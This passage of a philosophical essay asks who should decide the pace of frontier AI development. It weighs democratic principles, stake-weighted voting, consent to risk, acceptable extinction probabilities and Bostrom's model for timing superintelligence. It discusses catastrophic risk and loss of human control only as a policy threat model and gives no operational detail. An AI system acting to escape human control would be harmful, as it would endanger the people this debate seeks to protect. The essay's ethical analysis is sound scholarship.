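Counting only important interests might shorten the list. Arrhenius says that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but that the teachers' hair spray is their business if it destroys the ozone layer. Most decisions in AI, such as changing the tone of a chatbot, are like the curriculum. The pace of frontier AI is more like the hair spray, because a model that can do skilled work or break into computers may affect people in every country. Goodin's conclusion therefore sounds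 much less absurd for the pace of frontier AI than for a parking rule.

In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (in Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests*, 2024), Goodin explains why voting by territory once made sense. Neighbours dealt with one another more often than with strangers, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty, so distance was a convenient proxy for these differences. It is now a poor one, and he suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them.

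That would mean a separate electorate for the pace of AI, another for the climate, and so on. Whelan and Dahl both thought this made the principle unworkable. Theuns, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, adds that it makes the original puzzle worse, because someone must still decide what each issue is and whom it concerns. He also rejects a single global electorate, because he thinks its citizens could not hold a global democracy to account. Arrhenius could answer that these are faults in a method, not in the ideal, but a company or government that accepts the ideal still has to find a workable way of taking foreigners into account.

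### Everyone bound by the decision

Supporters of the all-subjected principle think that being affected by a decision isn't enough to give someone a vote on it. In 1989 Dahl wrote that the people should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association." A law that can put me in prison subjects me to someone else's will, whereas a frost in Brazil that raises the price of coffee only affects me.

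Abizadeh argues from coercion, which he says always reduces a person's independence. Even a slave whose master allows him plenty of choices is still subject to the master. States may use coercion, but a democracy must justify it to the people it coerces and let them take part in deciding how it is used. He adds that borders coerce foreigners, since guards turn them back and deport them, so a democracy owes foreigners a justification for its border controls too. His argument doesn't rely on the all-affected principle, and he concludes from it that there is in principle no fixed limit on who belongs to the people of a democracy.

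Miller agrees that subjection is usually the better reason for a vote. Laws backed by force shape a person's whole life, and people who can't vote on them risk domination by those who can. But he wants to keep the group of voters small, and Goodin objects that it won't stay small because states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to anyone in the world. Miller replies that a threat of prosecution doesn't shape the lives of most foreigners, because they have never heard of it. He admits that subjection is sometimes too narrow a test. If his residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, he should be able to join in, even though the association can't force him to do anything.

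The two principles give different results for a decision made in California. Suppose a company there is deciding when to train its next model, while Congress considers a law that would make it wait. A nurse in Ohio, an engineer in Shanghai and the translator in Nairobi all want a say.

| Person | All-affected principle (possible version), either decision | All-subjected principle, company's decision | All-subjected principle, federal law |
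|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in Ohio | A say | No say | A vote |
| Engineer in Shanghai | A say | No say | Disputed |
| Translator in Nairobi | A say | No say | No say |

Under the all-affected principle, all three count as part of the public, because the model might change the nurse's job, take the translator's clients or alter the military balance between the engineer's country and the United States. Under the all-subjected principle, none of them has a say in the company's choice, because the company can't give them orders. The nurse can vote for the Congress that makes the law, but if California passed its own law instead, she couldn't vote for the legislature that made it.

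The engineer's case is disputed because of American limits on chip sales to China. The United States threatens to punish sellers who break these limits, which keeps his employer from buying chips it could otherwise buy. Someone who follows Abizadeh might call this coercion and demand that Americans justify it to him. Miller would probably ask whether the rule shapes the engineer's life or only his company's purchases. Even if the engineer wins that argument, he has a claim over chip rules, but not obviously over when Americans train their models.

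The middle column shows a serious weakness in the all-subjected principle as a guide to AI. A private company could expose all three people to the same danger, and under the principle none of them would have a say in its decision. A defender could reply that the law protects the company's data centre, so an American who broke in to stop the training would go to prison, and that this gives the nurse a claim to help write the law. The translator would have a claim only if exposing her to danger without her consent wrongs her in some other way.

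### Say in proportion to stake

Even if everyone affected should have a say, it need not be an equal one. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice affects her interests, and strong feelings alone don't increase it. Where stakes are about equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in most general elections, the proposal leads to one person, one vote.

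Suppose 100 people must choose between fast and slow development. Fast development would make 60 of them better off by 1 unit each and the other 40 worse off by 3 units each. Everyone votes for whichever is better for them.

- *Equal votes:* speed wins by 60 to 40.
- *Votes weighted by stake:* slowness wins by 120 (40 × 3) to 60 (60 × 1).

With equal votes, the majority gains 60 units in total and the minority loses 120. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is disrespectful to let people with little at stake impose a large loss on others.

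They also prove a general result about weighted voting. Let *I*(*x*) be how well off a person is under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that turns this into a score. Suppose each person's vote between *x* and *y* is weighted by the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If everyone votes according to their interests, *x* wins when its supporters' gains in score add up to more than its opponents' losses, so the vote always picks the option with the higher total score.

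The result also rules out circular majorities, in which one majority prefers fast development to slow, another prefers slow development to a ban, and a third prefers a ban to fast development. This can happen with equal votes, but weighted votes give each option a single total, so the options can be ranked by their totals.

The function *f* can give extra weight to people who are badly off. If *f* is the square root, someone who falls from 4 units to 1 loses 1 point of score (from 2 to 1), while someone who falls from 100 to 97 loses about 0.15. The poorer person's vote then counts more than six times as much, although both lose 3 units. Angell and Huseby accept voting by stake but would leave this adjustment out, because they think that weights should depend only on how much a decision affects people and that social justice is a separate matter.

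### Who would measure the stakes

The example worked because it assumed the numbers. If each of the 40 stood to lose 1.4 units instead of 3, speed would win the weighted vote by 60 to 56. The result changes at 1.5 units, and nobody can measure the value of a year's delay to anyone that precisely.

The comparison is harder when the loss is only a possibility. Suppose the 40 face a 1% chance of losing 300 units each, an average loss of 3. If the chance is really 0.4%, the average loss is 1.2, and the totals favor speed by 60 to 48. Experts' estimates of the dangers of AI differ by far more than that. Whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide the outcome, and the people with the most information about frontier models work for the companies that want to train them.

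The polls on pace don't solve this, because they include no questions about how much people would gain or lose, and many people could not know the answer.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose a system that would not need an official to measure people's stakes. Each person gets the same total number of votes and divides them among the decisions that affect her. A nurse who cared most about AI could put half her votes there and fewer on housing. Angell and Huseby reject this because they think her weight on one decision should not depend on her weight on others. If AI and a housing law both threatened to ruin her, she would have to split her votes, while someone with only one serious worry could put all his votes on it.

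Measuring stakes by money would be simpler but would give the rich more power. Angell and Huseby argue that a sum's size doesn't show how much it matters to someone's life. A small group of poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who would lose a fortune.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that their principle is hard to apply and offer it as a guideline. They note that ordinary elections sometimes come close to it by accident. If more than 20 of the 60 who favour speed don't bother to vote, the 40 win. But turnout depends on interest in politics as well as on stakes, and the translator in Nairobi can't vote in an American election.

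The principle is easier to apply to the worst dangers. If the fear is that AI will kill everyone, each person has a life at stake, so the stakes are roughly equal and need little measuring. That is an argument for giving people in every country an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say their principle "cries out for the establishment of some kind of world government," since many decisions now affect the whole world. The problem of measurement remains for lost jobs and new medicines, where stakes vary a great deal.

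### People not yet born, children and the ill

People born in 2100 will live with the results of today's decisions but can't vote, answer a poll or object. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) calls this "presentist bias". Both versions of Dahl's rule leave them out in practice, although the all-affected principle seems to include them in theory.

The interests of future people probably favour some caution. A two-year delay would do very little harm to someone born in 2100, because she would still inherit whatever AI had made possible, but she could lose everything in a catastrophe. This holds only if the delay reduces the danger. If it just handed the lead to a less careful developer, she would be better off without it.

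Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees vote on behalf of people who can't represent themselves. For future generations, the trustees would be the whole electorate, and each voter would get an equal share of the voting power given to those generations.

The earlier example shows a problem with this. Suppose each of the 100 voters gets *c* extra votes for the unborn and casts them the same way as her own. Speed now has 60 × (1 + *c*) votes and slowness has 40 × (3 + *c*). When *c* is 3 they tie at 240 each, and above that speed wins. The more votes the unborn have, the closer the result comes to a simple count of the living. The scheme helps future people only if voters set aside their own interests when they cast the extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it would be insulting to assume that voters don't care about the future, but voters can care about it and still find it hard to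 vote against a job they need.

Children alive today will live with AI for longer than the adults who answer the polls. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend a minimum voting age because most children mature at similar ages, and a fixed age doesn't mark anyone out as inferior. They oppose giving parents their children's votes. Parents know what a child needs this week, but they have no special insight into her political interests in thirty years. So children's votes, too, would go to the whole electorate, which raises the same difficulty. Pollsters could already ask sixteen-year-olds directly, which would be a modest improvement.

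Seriously ill people may have strong reasons to want speed. Suppose that 5 of the 60 who gain from speed are ill, and that faster AI would bring each of them a treatment worth 20 units. Speed now wins by 155 votes (55 × 1 + 5 × 20) to 120. Weighting votes by stake therefore doesn't always favour caution, and an advocate of slower development who likes the first result has to accept this one too.

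How much an ill person has at stake depends on the options being compared, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair. A woman with two years to live may lose nothing from a six-week delay, but a great deal from a five-year one if AI would otherwise have produced a treatment in time. If the treatment would come too late either way, she has no stake of this kind, however much she hopes for it. People who are healthy today but will fall ill during the delay have the same interest in a cure and don't yet know it, so a hearing for patients' groups would miss them.

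### A vote, a hearing or protection from wrongs

Miller thinks the main mistake of the all-affected principle is its assumption that people should have a say in whatever affects them. A job applicant may have more at stake in an appointment than anyone else, but nobody thinks she should sit on the selection committee. Similarly, the employees of firms bidding for a government contract should not help award it. In both cases, the people affected can demand only that the decision be fair.

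He concludes that people whose interests are at stake are generally owed due consideration. Sometimes they should also have a chance to speak to the decision-makers and, in fewer cases still, a vote. In the terms set out earlier, due consideration means their interests have weight, and a chance to speak is input.

Miller's examples work because the selection committee is supposed to be impartial. An AI company that sets its own pace is more like an applicant who has appointed himself to the committee, since its executives and investors gain from the decision they are making. So Miller's reasoning supports keeping the translator off the committee, but it also supports taking the decision about pace away from the company and giving it to someone with less to gain. He doesn't discuss AI, and he could accept this conclusion without changing his view.

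A vote might not help the translator much anyway. Kenyans are less than 1% of the world's people and could lose every worldwide ballot on AI. Miller points out that adding a minority to an electorate doesn't guarantee it a better result. He notes that some defenders of the all-affected principle value taking part for its own sake, but he doubts that having interests at stake is enough to give someone a right to take part.

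Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* that any group of people may run its affairs together, however it came to be a group, as long as it does not impose harm on outsiders. Outsiders need no vote if the group respects that limit, and democracy requires a wider electorate only if the harm is unavoidable.

This could limit the pace of AI more strictly than a vote would, because a rule against harming the translator applies even when a majority would outvote her. If the company could make its model safe by waiting six months, it should wait, without any need for a worldwide referendum. If no delay would make the model safe enough, the company must either give it up or find a way to let the people at risk decide.

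It is hard to say which effects count as injuries. If the translator loses her clients because a model translates better and more cheaply, most people would call that competition, which wrongs nobody. If criminals use the model to shut down her city's hospitals, she has suffered an injury, though the company may say the criminals caused it. The mere chance of such an attack is even harder to classify. Protection from wrongs also gives her no say in what good AI might do, such as which diseases companies work on first.

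Of the three, giving foreigners due consideration and protecting them from injury have the strongest support. Both survive Miller's objections, and neither requires a worldwide electorate.

### Companies, countries and alliances

Who makes a decision still matters when it affects everyone and no worldwide electorate exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares three ways of developing advanced AI: private projects, a national project, and a partnership between companies, the United States and allied democracies. He calls a project legitimate if people can and do widely accept its process as fair, appropriate or right, and if it spreads the benefits broadly. He adds that AI may change society so deeply that it requires democratic consent.

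Belfield ranks companies last for legitimacy because, past a certain stage, a private firm would be making decisions for humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. A national project comes second, because one country would still be deciding for everyone. An alliance of governments comes first, provided they answer to their voters. He presents these rankings as his own judgements and as a contribution to an open debate. He reverses the order for feasibility, since corporate projects already exist.

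The case for the alliance over a single country is fairly strong, because more of the people affected could vote out a participating government, and each government could object to a plan that suited only the others. Belfield lists joint decision-making as a disadvantage for the United States, but it is much of the reason a German or a Korean would prefer the alliance.

The alliance would still leave out most of the world. The countries Belfield names as possible members, including those of the European Union, have about one-seventh of the world's population. Kenya, India and China are not among them. He excludes China deliberately, because he considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable given the high risk of espionage.

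His reasons for including particular allies also have little to do with who is affected. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Canada has cheap energy and skilled researchers. A country with none of these could have just as much to lose. To answer the translator in Nairobi, an alliance could assess the harm its plans might do abroad, hear objections from non-member governments, and promise them a share of the benefits. She still wouldn't have a vote, but she would have more than she can now demand from a company in California.

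## Consent to risk and the cost of delay

The translator in Nairobi can't vote on what an AI company does in California, but she may still have a complaint against it. Its work might kill her, and nobody has asked whether she accepts the danger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes this complaint with the story of a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model. The model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but nobody can calculate the odds of disaster, and it endangers eight billion people who, unlike the passengers, haven't been asked.

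The complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, unless a strong justification applies.
2. Training frontier models exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not consented to it.
4. No strong justification applies.
5. So training frontier models wrongs the people who have not consented.

If this argument is sound, a company wrongs each person who hasn't consented, even if opinion polls show that most people are happy for it to go ahead.

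### Driving and the problem of paralysis

Every car journey carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. If people had a right against every risk, nobody could drive to work or leave the house with a cold. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Robert Nozick raised it in 1974 and doubted that a theory of rights could provide a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities of harm.

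In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses everyday risks to challenge the consent argument. He argues that the danger AI poses to other people can't settle whether building it is wrong, since we may also run somebody over on the way to work or give a friend the flu. He adds that anyone who starts arguing about the size of the risk has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. The first point is correct, but arguing about the size of a risk doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism. A speed limit restricts how much risk drivers may impose, and a driver who breaks it can't excuse himself by adding up the benefits of arriving early.

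The most obvious repair, described in the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, is to give each right a probability limit below which it loses its force. Another is to allow risky acts as long as whoever takes the risk compensates anyone whose right they infringe. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the right against risk imposition can't survive without a good account of where the limit lies. Compensation doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

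Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes between judging a risk by how probable the harm is and judging it by how normal the harm would be. If making toast burns down a block of flats, something abnormal has happened, such as a fault in the wiring. Someone who points a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet at a neighbour and pulls the trigger will almost certainly not kill him, but if the neighbour dies, the gun has worked normally. This may be why making toast seems innocent and firing the revolver doesn't. If a frontier model killed people, investigators might find a freak fault, or they might find that the system had behaved as such systems often do. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 make the revolver a better comparison than it was a few years ago, although none of the break-ins was remotely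 lethal.

In two other approaches, whether a risk is acceptable depends on what the people exposed to it get in return. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians benefit from a system that lets others drive, since most of them also travel by road or eat food that lorries deliver. The translator faces the same danger from AI as a shareholder in San Francisco, but nobody has promised her any of the gains.

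T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives a similar result. On his view, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows careful driving, because a ban would be worse for each person than the risk is. Later contractualists disagree about whether to judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, or by the loss to whoever is hurt in the end. A vaccine that kills one child in a million but protects the rest is much easier to justify on the first test. The disagreement matters less for extinction, because it would kill everyone.

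So the driving objection doesn't defeat the first premise if "serious" excludes ordinary risks. But Hansson and Scanlon also accept benefits to the people at risk as a justification, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

### How much risk is tolerable

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that plenty of other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström won't name his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

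A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." He takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that such calculations leave out some of what matters about a risk. The average of 8,000 deaths doesn't reflect whether the people in danger volunteered or have even heard of the project.

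Other industries accept much less risk than Aaronson does. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. Aaronson's 2% is 200,000 times higher. The comparison is a little unfair, because Price's number covers one flight and Aaronson's covers the whole future development of AI. AI could also bring benefits that a flight can't, such as a cure for cancer. But passengers choose to fly, which makes the risk easier to justify than one they can't avoid.

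Price also describes the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, whereas the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. A limit on risk doesn't protect people if those who want to launch also estimate the risk.

Häggström warns against applying a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below a half at the 35th release. Each company could stay within the limit while together they probably killed everyone. A sensible limit therefore has to cover all companies' models combined, and no single company can guarantee that the others will keep to it.

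### What experts think the odds are

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often about 5%. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

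These numbers are estimates made without a record of past cases like the one an insurer would use. Researchers who build AI may not be especially good at forecasting its effects, and those who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The estimates also concern AI in general, so they don't mean that the next model has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Some people consider the risk negligible or too vague to assess. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged attention to present harms. Another sceptic, Fearon, asks how we can define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers that people once found viruses hard to conceive of, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The example shows that an inconceivable danger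 can be real, but many imagined dangers must also have come to nothing.

Price makes a better argument in his reply to the *Nature* editorial. He says that wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so anyone who dismisses it needs very strong evidence, and he thinks the editors had none. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.1%.

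A company could reject the second premise by denying any serious risk, but the leaders of the main companies can't easily do that. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Häggström reports that Amodei put the risk at between 10% and 25% that year. By his own estimate, then, the second premise is true of the project Amodei leads.

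### Tacit, hypothetical and majority consent

A diner who orders soup tacitly consents to pay for it, and she could have left without ordering. It is harder to argue that people tacitly consent to AI's risks by using chatbots or by living in countries that allow frontier training, because a person who cancels her chatbot subscription faces the same danger as before. David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. People have even less choice about AI, because its worst dangers would reach them in any country. Exposure to those dangers is much more like living near a liquefied gas plant than like eating saturated fat, two risks that Shrader-Frechette (1998) contrasts in *Risk*. Eating saturated fat is largely voluntary,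 but people are less free to choose whether they live near a gas plant.

Decker relies on hypothetical consent. He believes that if someone offered everyone now alive immortality in return for some risk of death, they would accept. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the average person would find such an offer absurd. Both are guessing, and the Future of Life Institute's survey gives Decker only limited support, since most respondents wanted strict conditions or a ban even though they valued the cures AI might bring.

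Even a correct guess that people would accept a risk wouldn't amount to their consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree if there is no time to wake her, but he has to ask a patient who is awake, however sure he is of her answer. Most of the people whom AI puts at risk can be asked, so there is no need to guess, although asking them all would be slow and expensive.

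Informed consent in medicine includes the right to refuse, so if AI development required it from everyone, one person could stop the whole industry. Hansson thinks anything weaker isn't informed consent, because people couldn't opt out. Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't fit large engineering projects and asks instead for democratic consent, which would need well-informed voters and elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign. In his later essay he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum.

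If 60% of the world agreed, though, about 3.3 billion people would still have refused. A majority can't consent to surgery on someone else, and although it can make the minority pay a tax, the minority usually keeps its other rights and can try to repeal the tax at the next election. A vote on AI would therefore be weak evidence that everyone had consented. It would be more useful under the fourth premise, as part of a justification for imposing the risk on the people who said no, and it would give a company much more justification than any has now.

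### A public veto on superintelligence

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. The public could therefore block a system that every scientist thought safe, which gives it a veto in the sense set out earlier. The prohibition would also continue if the public expressed no view, just as a patient's silence does not permit surgery.

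The veto belongs to the public as a whole, so one person couldn't stop everything. But "strong" could mean 55% or 80%, and support might be strong in India and weak in Germany. Someone would also have to decide which models count as superintelligence, since the prohibition wouldn't apply to more ordinary successors to today's models. And the public might not be able to withdraw its consent once a superintelligence existed.

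Judging by the Future of Life Institute's survey, the American public would use the veto at first, but many people might lift it once developers had proved superhuman AI safe and controllable.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty that would enforce such a prohibition, possibly for decades. It concedes that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. People who expect AI to improve medicine have a more direct objection to such a long delay.

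### The people who die in the meantime

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could develop cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. Bostrom is known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence and still takes them seriously, but he thinks the common comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because a person who declines to play is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and dying of the disease. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does.

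Decker goes further and calls extinction a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how individual and extinction risk affect people's impatience, identifies a difference that he passes over. Unless people are purely selfish, they can offset some of the loss from their own deaths by having children who outlive them, but not if everyone dies together. The translator may accept risks for a longer life and still care a great deal whether her daughter survives her.

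The delay argument is strongest when it compares the deaths a delay would allow with the deaths it would prevent. Let *D* be the number of people who die each year, *s* the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, and *N* the world's population. A year's delay then allows *s* × *D* deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *c*, it saves *c* × *N* lives on average. The two are equal when *c* = *s* × *D* / *N*.

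If 62 million people die each year and AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 31 million more deaths. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 31 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.38 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4.5% would therefore save more lives than it lost, but one that cut it from 5% to 4.9% would not.

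If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, a one-year delay would save more lives than it loses only if the initial risk is above about 3.8%. Researchers' estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that figure, so two people who agree about ethics and medicine could still disagree about a one-year delay. The one-tenth reduction is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much a year of safety work reduces the risk.

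By the same method, if Anthropic's six-week delay postponed all the benefits of AI by six weeks, about 3.6 million lives would be lost. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the total risk by about 0.04 percentage points. It will postpone the benefits by much less than six weeks, because rivals keep working and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. For the same reasons, it may not reduce the total risk by much.

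### Life-years and future people

The break-even point depends on what we count.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, if AI prevents half of deaths | 31 million | 8.2 billion | 0.38 points |
| Lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million | 8.2 billion | 0.08 points |
| Life-years, with ordinary medical progress | 310 million | 328 billion | 0.09 points |
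| Life-years, with lives of 1,400 years | 43 billion | 11.5 trillion | 0.38 points |
| Lives, including future generations | 31 million | 10,000 trillion | 0.0000003 points |

The two rows on life-years again assume that AI prevents half of deaths. With ordinary medical progress, each person it saves might live another 10 years, because most people who die are old. The average person would lose about 40 years in an extinction, so counting life-years makes delay look four times better than counting lives does. This advantage disappears if AI can stop ageing, because an 80-year-old who dies just before the cure then loses as many centuries as a child who dies in an extinction.

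Counting future generations changes the result most. Bostrom once estimated that the Earth could support 10,000 trillion future people, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions. If they all count, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it cuts the risk by only three parts in a billion. Almost any safety measure might do that, and the same calculation would justify delaying AI for many centuries. Decker objects that possible people have no claim on us, since even a slight change in the timing of conception would produce someone else. Häggström doesn't rely on future people either, because he considers counting them an impractical detour when the danger to people alive today is already so large.

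Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people. In a preface to the online version, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom begins by comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old at every age and live an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

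These high limits matter less to the debate about pace than they may seem to. They are an argument against never building superintelligence, whereas Amodei and most of the American public want to build AI more slowly. Bostrom's next model deals with that choice. The risk falls steadily as safety work continues, people keep dying in the meantime, and the best moment to launch is when another year of waiting would cost more than it saved. He gives the best delay as

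*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m* is the yearly death rate now, and *n* is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Across most of his examples the delay is no more than a few years.

Bostrom's formula is sound, but his value for *m*, the annual death rate, favours speed. He sets it at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate of that size gives people an average of 40 years left. The actual rate is about 0.76% a year (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people). Most people alive today will die in old age, so far fewer of them die during a short delay than his model assumes.

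If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's death rate gives a best delay of about eight months, with a launch at nearly 19% risk, while the actual death rate gives about eleven years and a launch at 6%. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so the right delay is somewhere in between, probably closer to eleven years. Bostrom also uses his death rate as the baseline in his more elaborate models, which allow for impatience and for a better quality of life after the launch.

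Those models support one kind of pause. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the capability exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. An earlier pause might wear out people's patience, push the work to less careful countries or the military, or let computing power build up so that progress jumps when the pause ends. But Amodei thinks today's models already show the failures that safety researchers need to study. If he is right, it is already worth using some of the time that Bostrom would save for later.

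### Whose attitude to the gamble

People differ widely from these averages. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. If she considers only her own survival, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. For a patient who has a 50% chance of dying this year and whom AI would certainly save, the cut would have to exceed 50 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. He adds that many people also care about the survival of others, so a grandmother might prefer a slower pace for her grandchild's sake.

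People with the same prospects can also differ in how much risk they will accept. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them. In one of his models, each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, which makes the best delays only somewhat longer. A stronger aversion to risk gives a very different result. Suppose a life of *L* years is worth *L* to the power *a*. If we know the highest risk of death someone would accept to double her remaining life, we can calculate *a*, and then the highest risk she would accept for 1,400 years instead of 40.

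| Lowest chance of survival she would accept to double her remaining life | Highest risk of extinction she would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 60% (close to Bostrom's setting) | 93% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 99% | 5% |

Someone in the bottom row understands the arithmetic. She values the life she has and doesn't think centuries more would make up for a serious chance of losing it. If Häggström is right about the average person, most people belong in that row or below it.

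A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right against a risk should depend on her attitude to risk, because that attitude shows how much she values what the right protects. This works well for a surgeon with one patient, but frontier AI exposes bold and cautious people to the same risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak suggests that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her rule would favour delay for most people, but it is less clear what it implies for a dying patient, for whom waiting is the greater danger.

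Developers' own attitude to risk is the weakest basis for setting the pace of frontier AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. Executives also stand to gain money and fame that other people won't share. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These are one man's estimates in an essay hostile to such views, so they are poor evidence of how common the views are. But even a developer with ordinary values has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should take with their lives.

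Bostrom's comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life can't perform it if she refuses. Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent." Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A developer who used it to justify launching would still have to explain why he could decide for everyone else.

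### Does waiting need consent too?

Nobody has asked the dying patient whether she agrees to a delay. If exposing people to death without their consent is wrong, she might say a government that slows AI wrongs her in the same way.

Her complaint is weaker if a company chooses to slow down. A drug company doesn't violate a patient's rights by extending a trial for a month, because she has no claim to a medicine that doesn't exist yet. A pause required by law is harder to defend, because the government would be stopping someone else from helping her. It is more like a police officer stopping an ambulance. The officer needs a good reason, such as failed brakes on a crowded street, but not the patient's permission. Governments already hold back new drugs until trials are complete, even though some patients die waiting.

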